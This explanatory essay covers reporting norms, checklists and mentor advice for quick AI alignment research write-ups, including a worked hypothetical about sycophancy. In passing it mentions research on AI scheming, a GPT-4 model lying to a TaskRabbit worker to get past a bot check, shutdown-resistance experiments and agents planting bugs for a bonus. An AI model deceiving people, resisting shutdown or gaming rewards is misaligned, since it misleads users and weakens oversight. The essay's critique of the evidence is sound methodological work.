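# Checklists and reporting norms for quick alignment research write-ups

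## Why quick alignment write-ups attract reporting norms

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Much of it is experimental, and the experiments can be short. A researcher might write some prompts, run them on a language model, count the answers and post the result online. A quick write-up is a post or preprint that reports a few weeks or months of work before any formal review. Other researchers, journalists and policymakers may act on the result before anyone has checked it. People in the field have therefore proposed reporting norms, which are expectations, enforced or not, about what a write-up must disclose. Some norms take the form of a checklist, a fixed list of questions that authors answer about their own paper, usually with yes, no or not applicable. Most experience with these tools comes from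 machine learning conferences, medicine and psychology, where formal review is routine.

### Who writes them, and who checks

Trainees write many of these reports. One large source is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to alignment research with established mentors. MATS (2026) scheduled a ten-week autumn fellowship, from 28 September to 4 December, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. At the 2025 summer programme's symposium, all 98 scholars contributed to a poster session, and ten teams gave talks based on research plans from the middle of the programme (MATS, 2025). Projects are still changing at this stage. One team building monitors to catch scheming AI agents trained on one dataset, tested on another and then switched to a different method. A single experiment can also take far less time than the fellowship. Another scholar presented Petri, an automated auditing tool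 meant to let a researcher test an alignment hypothesis in 10 to 20 minutes instead of spending weeks on a custom test environment.

Many of the results go to LessWrong, a public web forum, or to the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that shares its database. According to the 2021 version of the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Everyone else waited up to three days for a decision and, if rejected, got at least a one-sentence explanation. Their posts appeared on LessWrong immediately, whatever the Forum decided.

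A conference paper has to meet more requirements. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, authors submit anonymously, authors and reviewers declare conflicts of interest, and every paper must include a completed checklist (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026). The conference also encourages authors to upload their code for the reviewers. Under the timetable in NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), which also applies to the main track, reviewing was scheduled to start on 29 May, authors to see their reviews on 22 July, and discussion to end on 10 August, a period slightly longer than a MATS fellowship.

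The Alignment Forum's founders defended posting early because they expected immediate publication and rating by readers to serve a young field better than journals had. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), announcing a new peer-reviewed venue in *An Alignment Journal*, grant that forums and preprint servers avoid the delays of conferences, but think they generally give up any certification of quality to do so. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would re-test safety papers, argues that comment threads work as review only if outsiders study the work closely enough to find its limits and authors are willing to revise it. The plan's author thinks the first condition is unrealistic and the second often is too. When a reader objected that any finding important enough attracts critics without special effort, the author answered that other people have already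 built on it by the time critics appear.

It is hard to say how much alignment work escapes peer review, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) surveyed research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. Much of this research appeared in blog posts or social media threads, and as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the primary research articles they cited as evidence had yet passed formal peer review. Researchers often admitted that their findings were preliminary. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, opened one widely cited post by warning that the analysis was less rigorous than its standard for a published paper. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, approve of such warnings but point out that later writers can still cite the post as firmer evidence than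 it is.

### The faults that norms target

Most of the faults in quick alignment write-ups are older than alignment research. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, lists under-specified methods and metrics, selective reporting and conclusions that go beyond the evidence, all made worse by a preference for positive results. The alignment setting mainly changes the consequences of these faults.

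Undisclosed search, in which researchers try several variations and report only some, is the clearest reason quick alignment write-ups attract reporting norms. Every experiment involves researcher degrees of freedom, which are choices of model, prompt, metric, exclusions and analysis that a researcher can vary until a result looks good. A psychologist has to recruit and pay new participants for each variation. Someone benchmarking an ordinary machine learning model can rerun it for little money, but fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to vary. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on the behaviour of AI agents lack both constraints, since trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. Her example is a paper that reports results from GPT-4 and never mentions that the researchers also tested Claude and Gemini. *Prompt-Hacking*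 (2025) describes a similar practice in which a researcher who uses a language model to analyse data keeps editing the prompt until the output supports the desired conclusion.

Vaccaro also measured how much such choices can change a result. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward an arbitrary number seen earlier, under 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question and other settings. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have chosen settings that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse, and could even have chosen three models that gave the same result. The simulation shows that this is possible in one kind of experiment, but it does not measure how often alignment researchers do it.

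Trying many settings is a normal part of exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. The problem is presenting exploratory work as confirmatory.

Readers can't properly interpret a result without a baseline, which is a simpler method or condition to compare it with. In several studies, experimenters gave a model a task, then told it to shut down, and counted how often it kept working. These studies lacked a baseline. Summerfield and colleagues suggest measuring how often the same model wavers between two conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. If the rates match, the experiment has measured confusion over instructions and provides little evidence about self-preservation.

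Cherry-picked examples are repeated more widely than rates. The best-known case is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and lied to him to get past a test meant to block bots. Summerfield and colleagues note that retellings usually omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and that a researcher did the web browsing for the model.

Missing experimental detail can hide the cause of a result, and formal review does not always catch the omission. A paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, reported that training a model on human feedback can unintentionally teach it to mislead people. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples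 no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model, the program that scored the answers during training, was not given the story at all. The ICLR paper mentioned neither fact. When they fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the ICLR paper had reported a slight fall.

The original researchers said they had limited the information deliberately, and the repaired experiment covers only one of the paper's settings. The newer setup by itself also removed some of the effect, even when the stories were cut short again. The point still stands for readers of the paper, because the choice affected what the result meant whether or not it was deliberate.

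Readers can't criticise negative results that were never published. If one team finds that a promising detection method does no better than chance and doesn't report it, another team may spend a summer on the same method. The best-known figures come from psychology, where Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Unpublished failures and flexible analysis probably each explain part of that gap, and the 36% is not an estimate for alignment research.

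Overclaiming is stating a conclusion broader or more certain than the experiments support. Summerfield and colleagues object to the title "Language models often know when they are being evaluated" because the paper tested whether models could sort transcripts of other conversations into tests and real use. They argue that this is a different ability from noticing that one is being tested. Generalizing across models can also mislead. In one summer 2025 MATS project, the rate at which AI agents planted bugs to earn a bonus ranged from 6.6% for GPT-5 to 62.9% for Gemini, so a claim about "LLM agents" in general would have depended heavily on which models the team tested.

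### A hypothetical project

In an invented but not unusual project, a trainee has eight weeks to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence. The model gives flattering answers to 40% of 200 questions. The trainee adds an instruction to the prompt, runs another 200 questions, and the rate drops to 30%. The trainee tried fifteen wordings of the instruction but reports only the best, and ran no simpler comparison, such as an instruction of the same length that does not mention flattery. All the tests used one model, but the title describes a way to reduce sycophancy in "language models".

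Taken alone, the numbers look respectable. Flattering answers fell from 80 to 60, and a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.036. If the instruction had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points.

Even if none of the fifteen wordings has any effect, the best of them will show a drop this large about one time in four if the trainee runs a fresh comparison group for each wording, and about one time in seven if all fifteen share a single comparison group. If the winning wording does help, ten points is probably an overestimate, because the trainee picked that wording for having the largest drop. Readers of the write-up cannot correct for either problem without knowing about the other fourteen wordings. Vaccaro discusses a researcher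 who also tests fifteen prompts before settling on one, and she says that readers need this information but does not call the practice misconduct.

### What a norm can ask for, and how to judge it

Norms differ in what they demand of the trainee.

| The norm asks for | What the trainee would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the results of all fifteen wordings and name the one model in the title | The evidence is as weak as before, though readers can now discount it |
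| Access to materials | Post the prompts, questions, answers and scoring code | Nobody looks at them |
| Commitment in advance | Publish the chosen wording and the scoring rule before running the final test | The plan omits a baseline, and the trainee follows it faithfully |
| Better experiments | Test the winning wording on new questions and several models, beside a simpler instruction | The eight weeks run out |

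Access to materials makes it possible to reproduce a result, meaning to get the same numbers from the same code and data. Replication is a harder test because it checks the same claim with new code, data or models. The trainee's files might reproduce the numbers perfectly even if the claim fails on the next model. Researchers usually commit in advance through preregistration, a public, time-stamped statement of their hypotheses, methods and analysis made before they collect data. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the study plan and provisionally accept it before the results exist.

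One piece of advice can combine a demand for a better experiment with a demand for disclosure. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors that arise when researchers use language models to label text, recommends testing several models and prompts and reporting the full distribution of findings. The advice concerns labelling, but it applies to the trainee's project with little change.

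The answers to four questions show how much any reporting norm achieves. Suppose a fellowship asked the trainee to state how many prompts the project had tried.

1. Do researchers adopt the norm? The trainee may never see the question, or may skip it.
2. Are the answers accurate? The trainee may write "one", having forgotten the early attempts or decided that they do not count.
3. Do reports become more complete? An honest "fifteen" tells readers something new, while a "yes" in a box about prompt reporting may tell them nothing.
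4. Do findings become more reliable? The trainee might respond by retesting the best wording on fresh questions, or might publish the same ten points with a footnote.

A norm can do well on the first question and fail the last two. The result is formal compliance, which means satisfying a norm on paper without changing the experiment or what readers learn about it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot that suggests limitations sections are one place to watch for it. Of ten alignment papers, nine had a substantive discussion of limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone while proposing a new code of norms for the field, and a new paper can seldom cite a replication of a claim it is the first to make. Still, he calls the limitations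 marker a low bar, and the trainee could meet it by adding a paragraph that concedes the result may not hold for other models, while keeping a title that claims it does.

The fourth question takes the most resources to answer, because someone has to run the experiment again. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll needed about eight high-end processors for three days for each training run, and their computing budget allowed only one run at a time.

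## What mentors advise, and what their advice rests on

Much of the advice that mentors publish for trainees is to look for flaws in their own experiments before anyone else can. Nobody enforces this advice or asks trainees to sign anything. The most detailed version comes from Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. He began a series of posts in April 2025 with *How I think about my research process*, and in May he published a guide to writing up results, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. Both draw on his experience supervising more than 20 papers.

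### Nanda's stages of research

Nanda thinks beginners can often leave the choice of problem to a mentor. After that, a project passes through exploration, understanding and distillation.

Exploration can start from a question as loose as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. The aim is to gather information quickly by running many small experiments and plotting the results in different ways. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis. At this stage, he wants researchers to doubt mainly whether their list of possible explanations is complete. They can become attached to one or two ideas, so they should keep most of the probability on explanations nobody has thought of yet. Believing something false for a while does little harm if they keep trying to disprove it, and studying a single prompt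 in depth is fine.

The understanding stage begins once the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to test, such as the idea that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. The researcher then has to question the experiments, because a bug or a more mundane explanation might produce the same result, and a simple baseline might do just as well. Nanda expects more quantitative evidence and fewer case studies at this stage. It resembles confirmatory work but is looser, because he expects researchers to return to exploration whenever a hypothesis turns out to be badly posed.

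Distillation means compressing the findings into a few claims and building a case that would persuade a sceptical outsider. This is harder than convincing oneself, since the outsider doubts more and has seen less of the evidence. The researcher also has to resist telling the most flattering story, which may leave out a negative result or an awkward limitation. If writing exposes a hole in the case, Nanda advises going back to an earlier stage.

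He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he sees a simple, boring explanation for the result that its authors never tested. His estimate is an impression from reading and supervising, not the result of a study in which several people graded a sample of papers. Calling a paper useless is also different from calling it false.

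Nanda also observes, as a mentor, that telling people to try harder to be sceptical works fairly badly, because people who aren't sceptical enough feel as if they are doing ordinary research. If he is right, a norm that only asks for rigour will change very little, and the useful part of his advice is the list of specific things to do.

### The checks he recommends

Nanda wants researchers who include examples of a model's behaviour in a write-up to explain how they chose them, and ideally to include some random ones for context. He makes an exception for claims that something happens at least once, where a single trustworthy example is enough. The story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker is weaker evidence even for a claim of this kind because a researcher helped the model with the browsing.

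He also asks researchers to track which results they got before they formed a claim and which they got after. A result that matches an earlier prediction is more impressive than one that inspired the claim. Preregistration is a stricter form of this habit.

For surprising or important results, Nanda tries to rewrite the key experiment from scratch or reach the same evidence in a different way. He advises checking every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, before starting on the paper. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 75%, which would allow one of four experiments to go unchecked, but he prioritizes the critical ones. These checks catch bugs but can't replace disclosure. The researchers who cut the stories short in the ICLR 2025 experiment said they had limited the information deliberately. Rebuilding their code would have reproduced that choice without telling readers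 about it.

Nanda advises distrusting any exploratory result that does not reach p < .001, because a researcher might have tried a vast number of hypotheses. He cites a 2021 analysis by Gordon and colleagues of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74% of findings originally reported at p ≤ .005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05. These are the only replication rates he cites for this advice, and they come from a field where each new hypothesis takes more effort to try than in machine learning. He also says that tests of this kind are fairly rare in machine learning anyway.

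One practical advantage of the threshold is that it works even when the researcher hides the search. In the invented sycophancy project, the best of fifteen useless wordings had up to a one in four chance of looking as good as the result the trainee reported. At p < .001, that chance falls below one in a hundred. But in a long enough search, some useless configurations will still pass by luck. Someone who tried 2,430 of them, the number in Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, should expect two or three to pass.

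Authors do most of these checks in private, so a reader can't tell whether an author checked 75% of the experiments or none. Nanda asks authors to say how they picked their examples and to describe their methods in full, but not to report which experiments they re-implemented.

### A prediction that came true for the wrong reason

Nanda's warning about predictions comes from one of his own papers, in which a small network had to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. The network received two of the 120 possible reorderings of five items and had to output the single reordering equivalent to applying one after the other.

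Before the key evidence came in, Nanda formed a hypothesis about how the network would combine reorderings of a list. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, turns each reordering into a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that combining reorderings becomes multiplying matrices. He expected the network to learn something equivalent. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023), which he co-wrote, reported results that seemed to confirm this, and he felt very confident. In one network trained on five-item lists, the predicted features accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the weights that read in the inputs and in those that produced the answers. Removing the predicted terms from the network's internal activity ruined its performance, and keeping only those terms did no damage.

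Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup on lists of five and six items in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a completely different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts reorderings into sets, such as all those that put a particular item in a particular position. Five items and five positions give 25 such sets. A network that can tell which of the 25 the answer belongs to can identify the answer without multiplying matrices. They tested each part of the proposed mechanism with causal experiments, and say it took extensive effort to understand why the two teams had interpreted the same kind of network so differently.

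Nanda's prediction could succeed because the rival explanation predicts many of the same traces. Stander and colleagues explain that some of the patterns representation theory picks out also describe functions that depend only on where a few items go. A network that sorts by position would therefore fill its weights with the features the matrix theory had predicted. One of the original results fitted less well, as the predicted features accounted for about 59% of the variation in that network's final outputs, compared with 95–99% in networks trained on a simpler task equivalent to clock arithmetic.

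The replacement was also incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both earlier papers had left much of the internal structure unexplained, and proposed an account that combined their explanations. It tested the account by using it to prove guarantees about a network's performance. The proofs gave strong evidence for the account in a large fraction of the networks, but many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the new account either. Theorists were still analysing how networks learn this kind of task in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026).

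Tracking predictions stops a researcher from inventing a hypothesis to fit the results and presenting it as a forecast. In this case the researcher's forecast was honest but still misled him, because he had not compared it with an alternative that predicted the same things. A public preregistration would not have helped unless it had named that alternative. A second team corrected the mistake by starting again with the same architecture, on a problem far smaller and better understood than most alignment questions.

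### Where other mentors agree and differ

Ethan Perez, who supervises projects inside and outside Anthropic, published *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* in 2024. His advice covers experimental work on language models and explicitly excludes interpretability, the field Nanda mostly has in mind. Perez gives rough weights to the qualities he sees in strong collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly accounts for 70% (45 for implementation speed and 25 for making things work), driving the project's direction for 20%, clear communication for 5%, and all other qualities together for the remaining 5%.

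Perez gives verification no weight of its own, though he does not seem indifferent to it. His list includes designing good experiments under direction, and he says that preparing a paper takes two to four weeks or more, partly because authors discover that they are missing experiments. He is also describing junior collaborators who show their results every week to a supervisor, who may notice errors. A trainee who adopts the weights without such a supervisor loses that protection.

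Perez says researchers should try many things, because the fifth or twentieth on a list may be the first that works. The sycophancy trainee who tried fifteen wordings was following this advice. It is sensible advice for finding an effect, but it leads to the undisclosed search that makes the effect hard to interpret. Perez also recommends keeping a running document, to which he often adds results as they come in so that he and his collaborators can refer to them. The same log would let the trainee report all fifteen attempts. Nanda suggests keeping a document of particularly interesting results, which helps researchers spot connections but would be a poor record of what failed.

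Sebastian Farquhar's *How to Write ML Papers* (2024) is about presentation. He wants the introduction to say what kinds of evidence readers should not expect. He also wants authors to double and triple check their descriptions of graphs, because he very often reviews papers that get them plainly wrong. If a method evolved through many choices, he would usually describe only the final one in the main text and put the evidence for it in an appendix. The fifteen wordings would go in that appendix, which helps only if the trainee includes it and someone reads it.

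Jacob Steinhardt's best-known advice on reporting is in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, an article he wrote with Zachary Lipton. They ask authors to explain what worked and why, in addition to how well it worked. They recommend analysing errors, checking whether results survive changes of settings or data, and running ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. They also want authors to separate speculation from explanation, and they give examples from their own papers where they failed to do this.

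| | Nanda | Perez | Farquhar | Lipton and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives the researcher tried | Track what came before and after the claim | Keep a log for the team | Put comparisons in an appendix | Show which changes produced the gain |
| Limitations | Discuss them extensively | No specific advice | Admit them in their own section, and say which may not matter | Label speculation |
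| Releasing code | Share it, with instructions and a demonstration if time allows | No specific advice | No specific advice | No specific advice |

Perez leaves writing to a separate guide, which he describes as mostly about style and clarity. None of the four asks researchers to report how many prompts, models and metrics they tried, although those are the numbers a reader of the sycophancy result would most need.

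They also differ on how far authors may promote their work. Farquhar accepts an introduction that is "a little boosterish", within limits, and reserves full candour for the limitations section. Nanda wants authors to inform rather than persuade throughout, and to acknowledge limitations up front, but he advises his own trainees to tailor finished work to conference reviewers, then undo any changes that made it worse before posting the public version. Farquhar's allowance seems riskier for a quick write-up because, by his own account, most readers don't read past the abstract.

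Nanda and Steinhardt value negative results differently. Nanda counts a failed test of a promising idea as a valuable contribution. Steinhardt is much less keen on publishing failures unless the researcher has found out why the idea failed, since one failed attempt rules out only a tiny fraction of the ways to try it. Nanda shares some of this worry and notes that a project can also fail through incompetence or bad luck. An eight-week project may well end before anyone can tell why it failed.

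### Moving fast and checking

All of this takes time, but Nanda and Perez both also recommend working quickly. Perez suggests keeping an experiment running almost constantly, and designing the ones that are run often to finish within about 16 hours so that results are ready each morning. He quotes Steinhardt's principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible.

Nanda mostly recommends speed at one stage of research and care at another. During exploration, he advises researchers to run rough experiments that would quickly reveal a doomed idea, and to postpone slow, conclusive ones until it is clear which are worth running. During distillation, they should run a more decisive version of the key experiment, perhaps with more models or larger samples. Checking also takes less effort when experiments are fast. On whether people can move too fast, he concedes that sloppiness introduces bugs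 that waste time later, says the balance is hard, and recommends trying things to see how they go.

The answer is reasonable, but it depends on trainees reaching the last stage with time to spare. Nanda usually tells trainees to start writing a month before a conference deadline. Perez's estimate is two to four weeks, usually closer to four for a first paper. Either could take up half of an eight-week project, and trainees who explore until week seven will have to post without the checks.

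Several readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts raised a deeper version of the objection, suggesting that a faster, noisier literature might make more progress overall than a careful one. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that a breakthrough paper on image recognition used several techniques without ablations, that some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, and that the extra experiments might not have been worth the delay. But they reply that meeting their standards often takes only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing. If an idea can't be shared without breaking the standards, they would rather people shared it anyway.

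"A few days" is plausible for the sycophancy trainee, who only has to send more questions to a model, but less so for projects that train models, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did.

### What experience can show

Few of these mentors claim any basis for their advice beyond experience. Lipton and Steinhardt call their suggestions preliminary and base them on "personal experiences and impressions". Nicholas Carlini says in *How to win a best paper award* (2026) that he is describing his own process for his own field.

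Experience still counts as evidence. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, credits him with mentoring 50 junior researchers. Mentors see bugs, abandoned analyses and early drafts that readers of the finished paper never see, so they are well placed to know which mistakes happen and how they look while someone is making them.

There is also independent evidence for some of those mistakes. Nanda tells researchers to put real effort into the baseline, because people naturally tune their own method harder. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, who showed in 2018 that a series of improvements in language modelling came from better tuning rather than from the new designs that earlier papers had credited. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

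Even when mentors have evidence that a mistake is common, they rarely have a comparison group to show that their advice prevents it. Trainees who do well may already have been careful, and they also get weekly meetings, unlike a stranger who reads the post. The available measures of success are jobs and output, which are weak evidence of whether findings held up. Wiblin reports that seven of Nanda's 50 trainees now work at major AI companies. Steinhardt compares his own output before and after he changed how he ordered his work. He had made little progress for over a year, then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed.

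The mentors read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Farquhar thanks Nanda for comments on his draft and refers readers to Steinhardt's writing advice. Nanda and Perez both recommend Steinhardt's post on research strategy.

Nobody seems to have studied whether readers follow this advice, and the evidence that they do is anecdotal. LASR Labs, a research programme, linked to Perez's tips in several calls for applications, and one of Perez's fellows turned the tips into flashcards. The same fellow observed that Perez's trainees routinely book too few meetings with him, although the tips urge them to book more. Another reader added Nanda's principles to the standing instructions of an AI coding assistant, but said he had not yet tested them systematically enough to know how much they helped. Nanda does not claim to follow his own writing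 advice, "especially in blog posts", the form that many quick write-ups take.

### The sycophancy project with a mentor's advice

None of these mentors would object to trying the fifteen wordings as exploration. Following their advice, the trainee would log the rate of flattering answers for each wording, choose the best, and write down a prediction for new questions before running them. The trainee would also add the missing baseline and put some effort into making it strong. A second scoring program, or a hundred answers scored by hand, would test whether the first program was counting flattery or merely politeness. Reading a random sample of answers from each condition would also help.

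The experiment would need more than 200 questions. Perez says he would probably not go below 300 examples for a clean signal and considers 1,000 pretty safe, based partly on experiments that looked for trends across model sizes. With 300 questions per condition, a drop from 40% to 30% gives a p-value of about 0.01, which still fails Nanda's threshold for exploratory findings, but the same drop passes easily with 1,000. This calculation assumes that the questions differ from one another, and near-copies would make the result look more certain than it is.

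Suppose that on 1,000 new questions the best wording lowers the rate only from 40% to 36% (p ≈ 0.07). Nanda would probably want the trainee to post this, with the model named in the title and the limitations near the top. Steinhardt would first want to know why the effect shrank. The trainee can partly explain this from the log, which shows that the original ten-point drop was the largest of fifteen tries and so probably owed something to luck.

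## What fellowships and alignment venues ask for

Fellowships can require practices that a mentor's blog post can only recommend, such as keeping a log or running a baseline, because they set the deadlines, pick the reviewers and decide who gets more funding. In their public documents, most fellowships require trainees to produce something and explain why it matters, but ask much less about what the trainees tried along the way.

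### Research plans and talks at MATS

MATS fellows have traditionally submitted a research plan midway through the programme and presented their work at the end. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) called for two to five pages and an estimated five to eight hours of work. Fellows had to describe a threat model (a way advanced AI could cause harm) and a theory of change (how the project might reduce that harm). They also listed their planned experiments and outputs, and the main ways the project could fail.

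Reviewers marked the plan out of 100, with 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. A plan earned marks for stating key assumptions and uncertainties. Reviewers also considered whether the work would yield enough information to judge the project's success, so a strict reviewer might have marked down a plan without a baseline. But the rubric did not mention baselines, sample sizes or how many prompts and models a fellow expected to try. The sycophancy trainee could have scored well without deciding how to choose among fifteen wordings.

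MATS modelled the plan on a grant application and wanted fellows to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders, which may account for the weighting. Fellows could depart from the plan and could publish it. A published plan would work as a loose preregistration, although a fellow halfway through a project may already have seen much of the data. AI Safety Camp (AISC) posts the final plan of every accepted project on its website, so readers can compare it with what the team later reports.

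MATS also had audience members score the final talks in 2023. Under the rubric in MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), they could award up to 50 points for explaining the project and its findings, 30 for explaining why it mattered and 20 for style. The 30-point category included discussing risks and being open about reasoning. No category covered whether the experiment could support the findings. Speakers could present incomplete results. MATS warned them that funders might be in the room and that a talk could affect later funding applications.

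The milestones now carry more weight because MATS uses a double-blind review of them, along with the mentor's endorsement, to decide which fellows receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months (MATS, 2026). According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, roughly 80% of fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts received one.

Plan scores have predicted very little. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), an unsigned analysis whose title uses two abbreviations for the research plan, compared the scores with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23, then 0.11, then 0.06. Correlations with later publications ranged from −0.04 to 0.08. The analyst sees a decline in the correlations with mentors' ratings, but with 72 to 98 fellows per cohort, chance could easily produce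 a drop that large. Even the 0.23 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.44.

Mentors' ratings are also imprecise. In a companion overview, MATS (2026) found that the separate parts of each rating mostly rise and fall together, as if mentors scored every part from one general impression. A fellow who impressed a mentor by working fast might therefore get high marks on every part. Neither the ratings nor the publication counts measure whether findings held up, so the weak correlations leave open whether writing a plan improves an experiment.

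### Programmes built around a paper

LASR Labs, based in London, requires each team to write a paper. Its next round runs for 13 weeks from 11 January 2027, with teams of three or four working under an experienced researcher. After a week comparing possible projects, each team has 12 weeks to write the paper and either submit it to a conference or workshop or post it as a preprint. That choice determines which reporting norms apply, since a team that posts a preprint may not have to complete a checklist like the one at NeurIPS. LASR's call for applications sets no reporting standard of its own, but it presents the full-time team as a source of rigour. This is plausible because people who share code can catch each other's bugs.

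The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and aims for a public output such as a paper. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. The call for applications lists no disclosure requirements for the output. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing, so cost would rarely stop them from running a baseline in a project like the sycophancy one.

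SPAR, another mentored research programme, screens the mentors who lead its projects. It typically wants them to have at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, and junior mentors must propose projects close to their existing work. These requirements may improve supervision, but they don't cover what trainees should report.

### Weekend sprints

Apart Research runs short competitions, called sprints or hackathons, in which teams go from an idea to a write-up in two or three days. At one event, described in *Running the Bogotá hub*, teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for a three-day sprint in April 2026. Teams had to submit a short write-up, plus code and data if applicable, and more than 40 judges would score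 it on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. These rules are more explicit about code than the MATS, Anthropic and LASR documents described above.

They also planned to check each submission for information hazards (details that could help someone cause harm) and to restrict any code or data that made misuse easier. These restrictions are sensible for work on DNA synthesis, but they mean readers cannot always reproduce the result.

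After the sprint, teams hoping to enter Apart's follow-up programme have about two weeks to turn their submission into a blog post. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* asks them to explain how their work differs from the most similar earlier work, and suggests adding limitations, an uncertainty analysis and more samples. A team could meet these specific requests in two weeks. Apart also warns that teams who try to improve their methods are likely to take on too much. A team with the sycophancy result might therefore add questions and error bars but not the missing baseline.

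| | Output | Deadline | Who reviews it | What authors must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Research plan, then a poster | Midway and at the end of 10–12 weeks | The mentor, plus double-blind reviewers for the extension | In the 2024 plan: assumptions, uncertainties and possible failures. No standard found for posters |
| Anthropic Fellows | A public output such as a paper, as an aim | Four months | Works closely with an Anthropic mentor; no formal review described | No standard found |
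| LASR Labs | A paper | 13 weeks | The supervisor, plus outside reviewers if the team chooses a conference or workshop | No standard found |
| Apart sprint, April 2026 | A short write-up | Three days | More than 40 judges | Code and data, if applicable |
| Apart follow-up post | A blog post | 13–15 days after the invitation | Apart's staff | Limitations, earlier work and uncertainty, as requests |

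### What mentors look for in applicants

Fellowships can reward good reporting when they select applicants. LASR wants applicants who can explain the outcomes and implications of their experiments and reason transparently. MATS mentors publish their own criteria. In their listing, Luca Righetti and Seth Donoughe ask for a "skeptical mindset" and transparent reasoning from people who will work on threat models. For evaluations they ask for engineering skills and knowledge of biosecurity, although transparency matters there too, because researchers can choose among many prompts and metrics.

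Nanda runs a research sprint for people who want to join his MATS stream. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, planned to interview some of the participants Nanda could not take. In his listing, Conmy calls fast execution highly important and says his projects can involve comparing safety techniques with baselines.

A short research task lets a mentor see how an applicant handles an awkward result, which a coding test doesn't. MATS also has reason to doubt how much its own coding test reveals, because in three cohorts scores predicted who got in but had essentially no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The lack of correlation may be partly because applicants with low scores were less likely to be admitted and rated.

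### Deadlines, careers and supervision

A fixed end date encourages trainees to publish whatever they have. The MATS extension eases this pressure for the roughly 75% of fellows who continue, and MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. But the decision to extend depends on work from the first 12 weeks, so fellows still need something to show by then.

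A good result can also start a career. LASR tells applicants that the programme will give them "a published result and evidence that you can do research". Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full time, so the fellowship is partly a long job trial. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* describes a survey in which 123 alumni credited the programme with connections and stronger CVs more often than with directly improving their skills. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Apart Research's weekend-long *AI Manipulation Hackathon* offered top teams cash, a route into a fellowship and a place at a workshop in Paris.

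None of these rewards formally depends on a positive result. A trainee who shows that a popular detection method fails could impress an employer as much as one who invents a new method. A failure that the trainee can't explain is a harder case, and Steinhardt would mostly not want it published.

Supervision provides some protection, since mentors risk their reputations on work they co-author. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, including at least one hour meeting with their mentor, with more contact by message. Research managers also meet most fellows weekly, mainly to help with strategy and keep projects moving.

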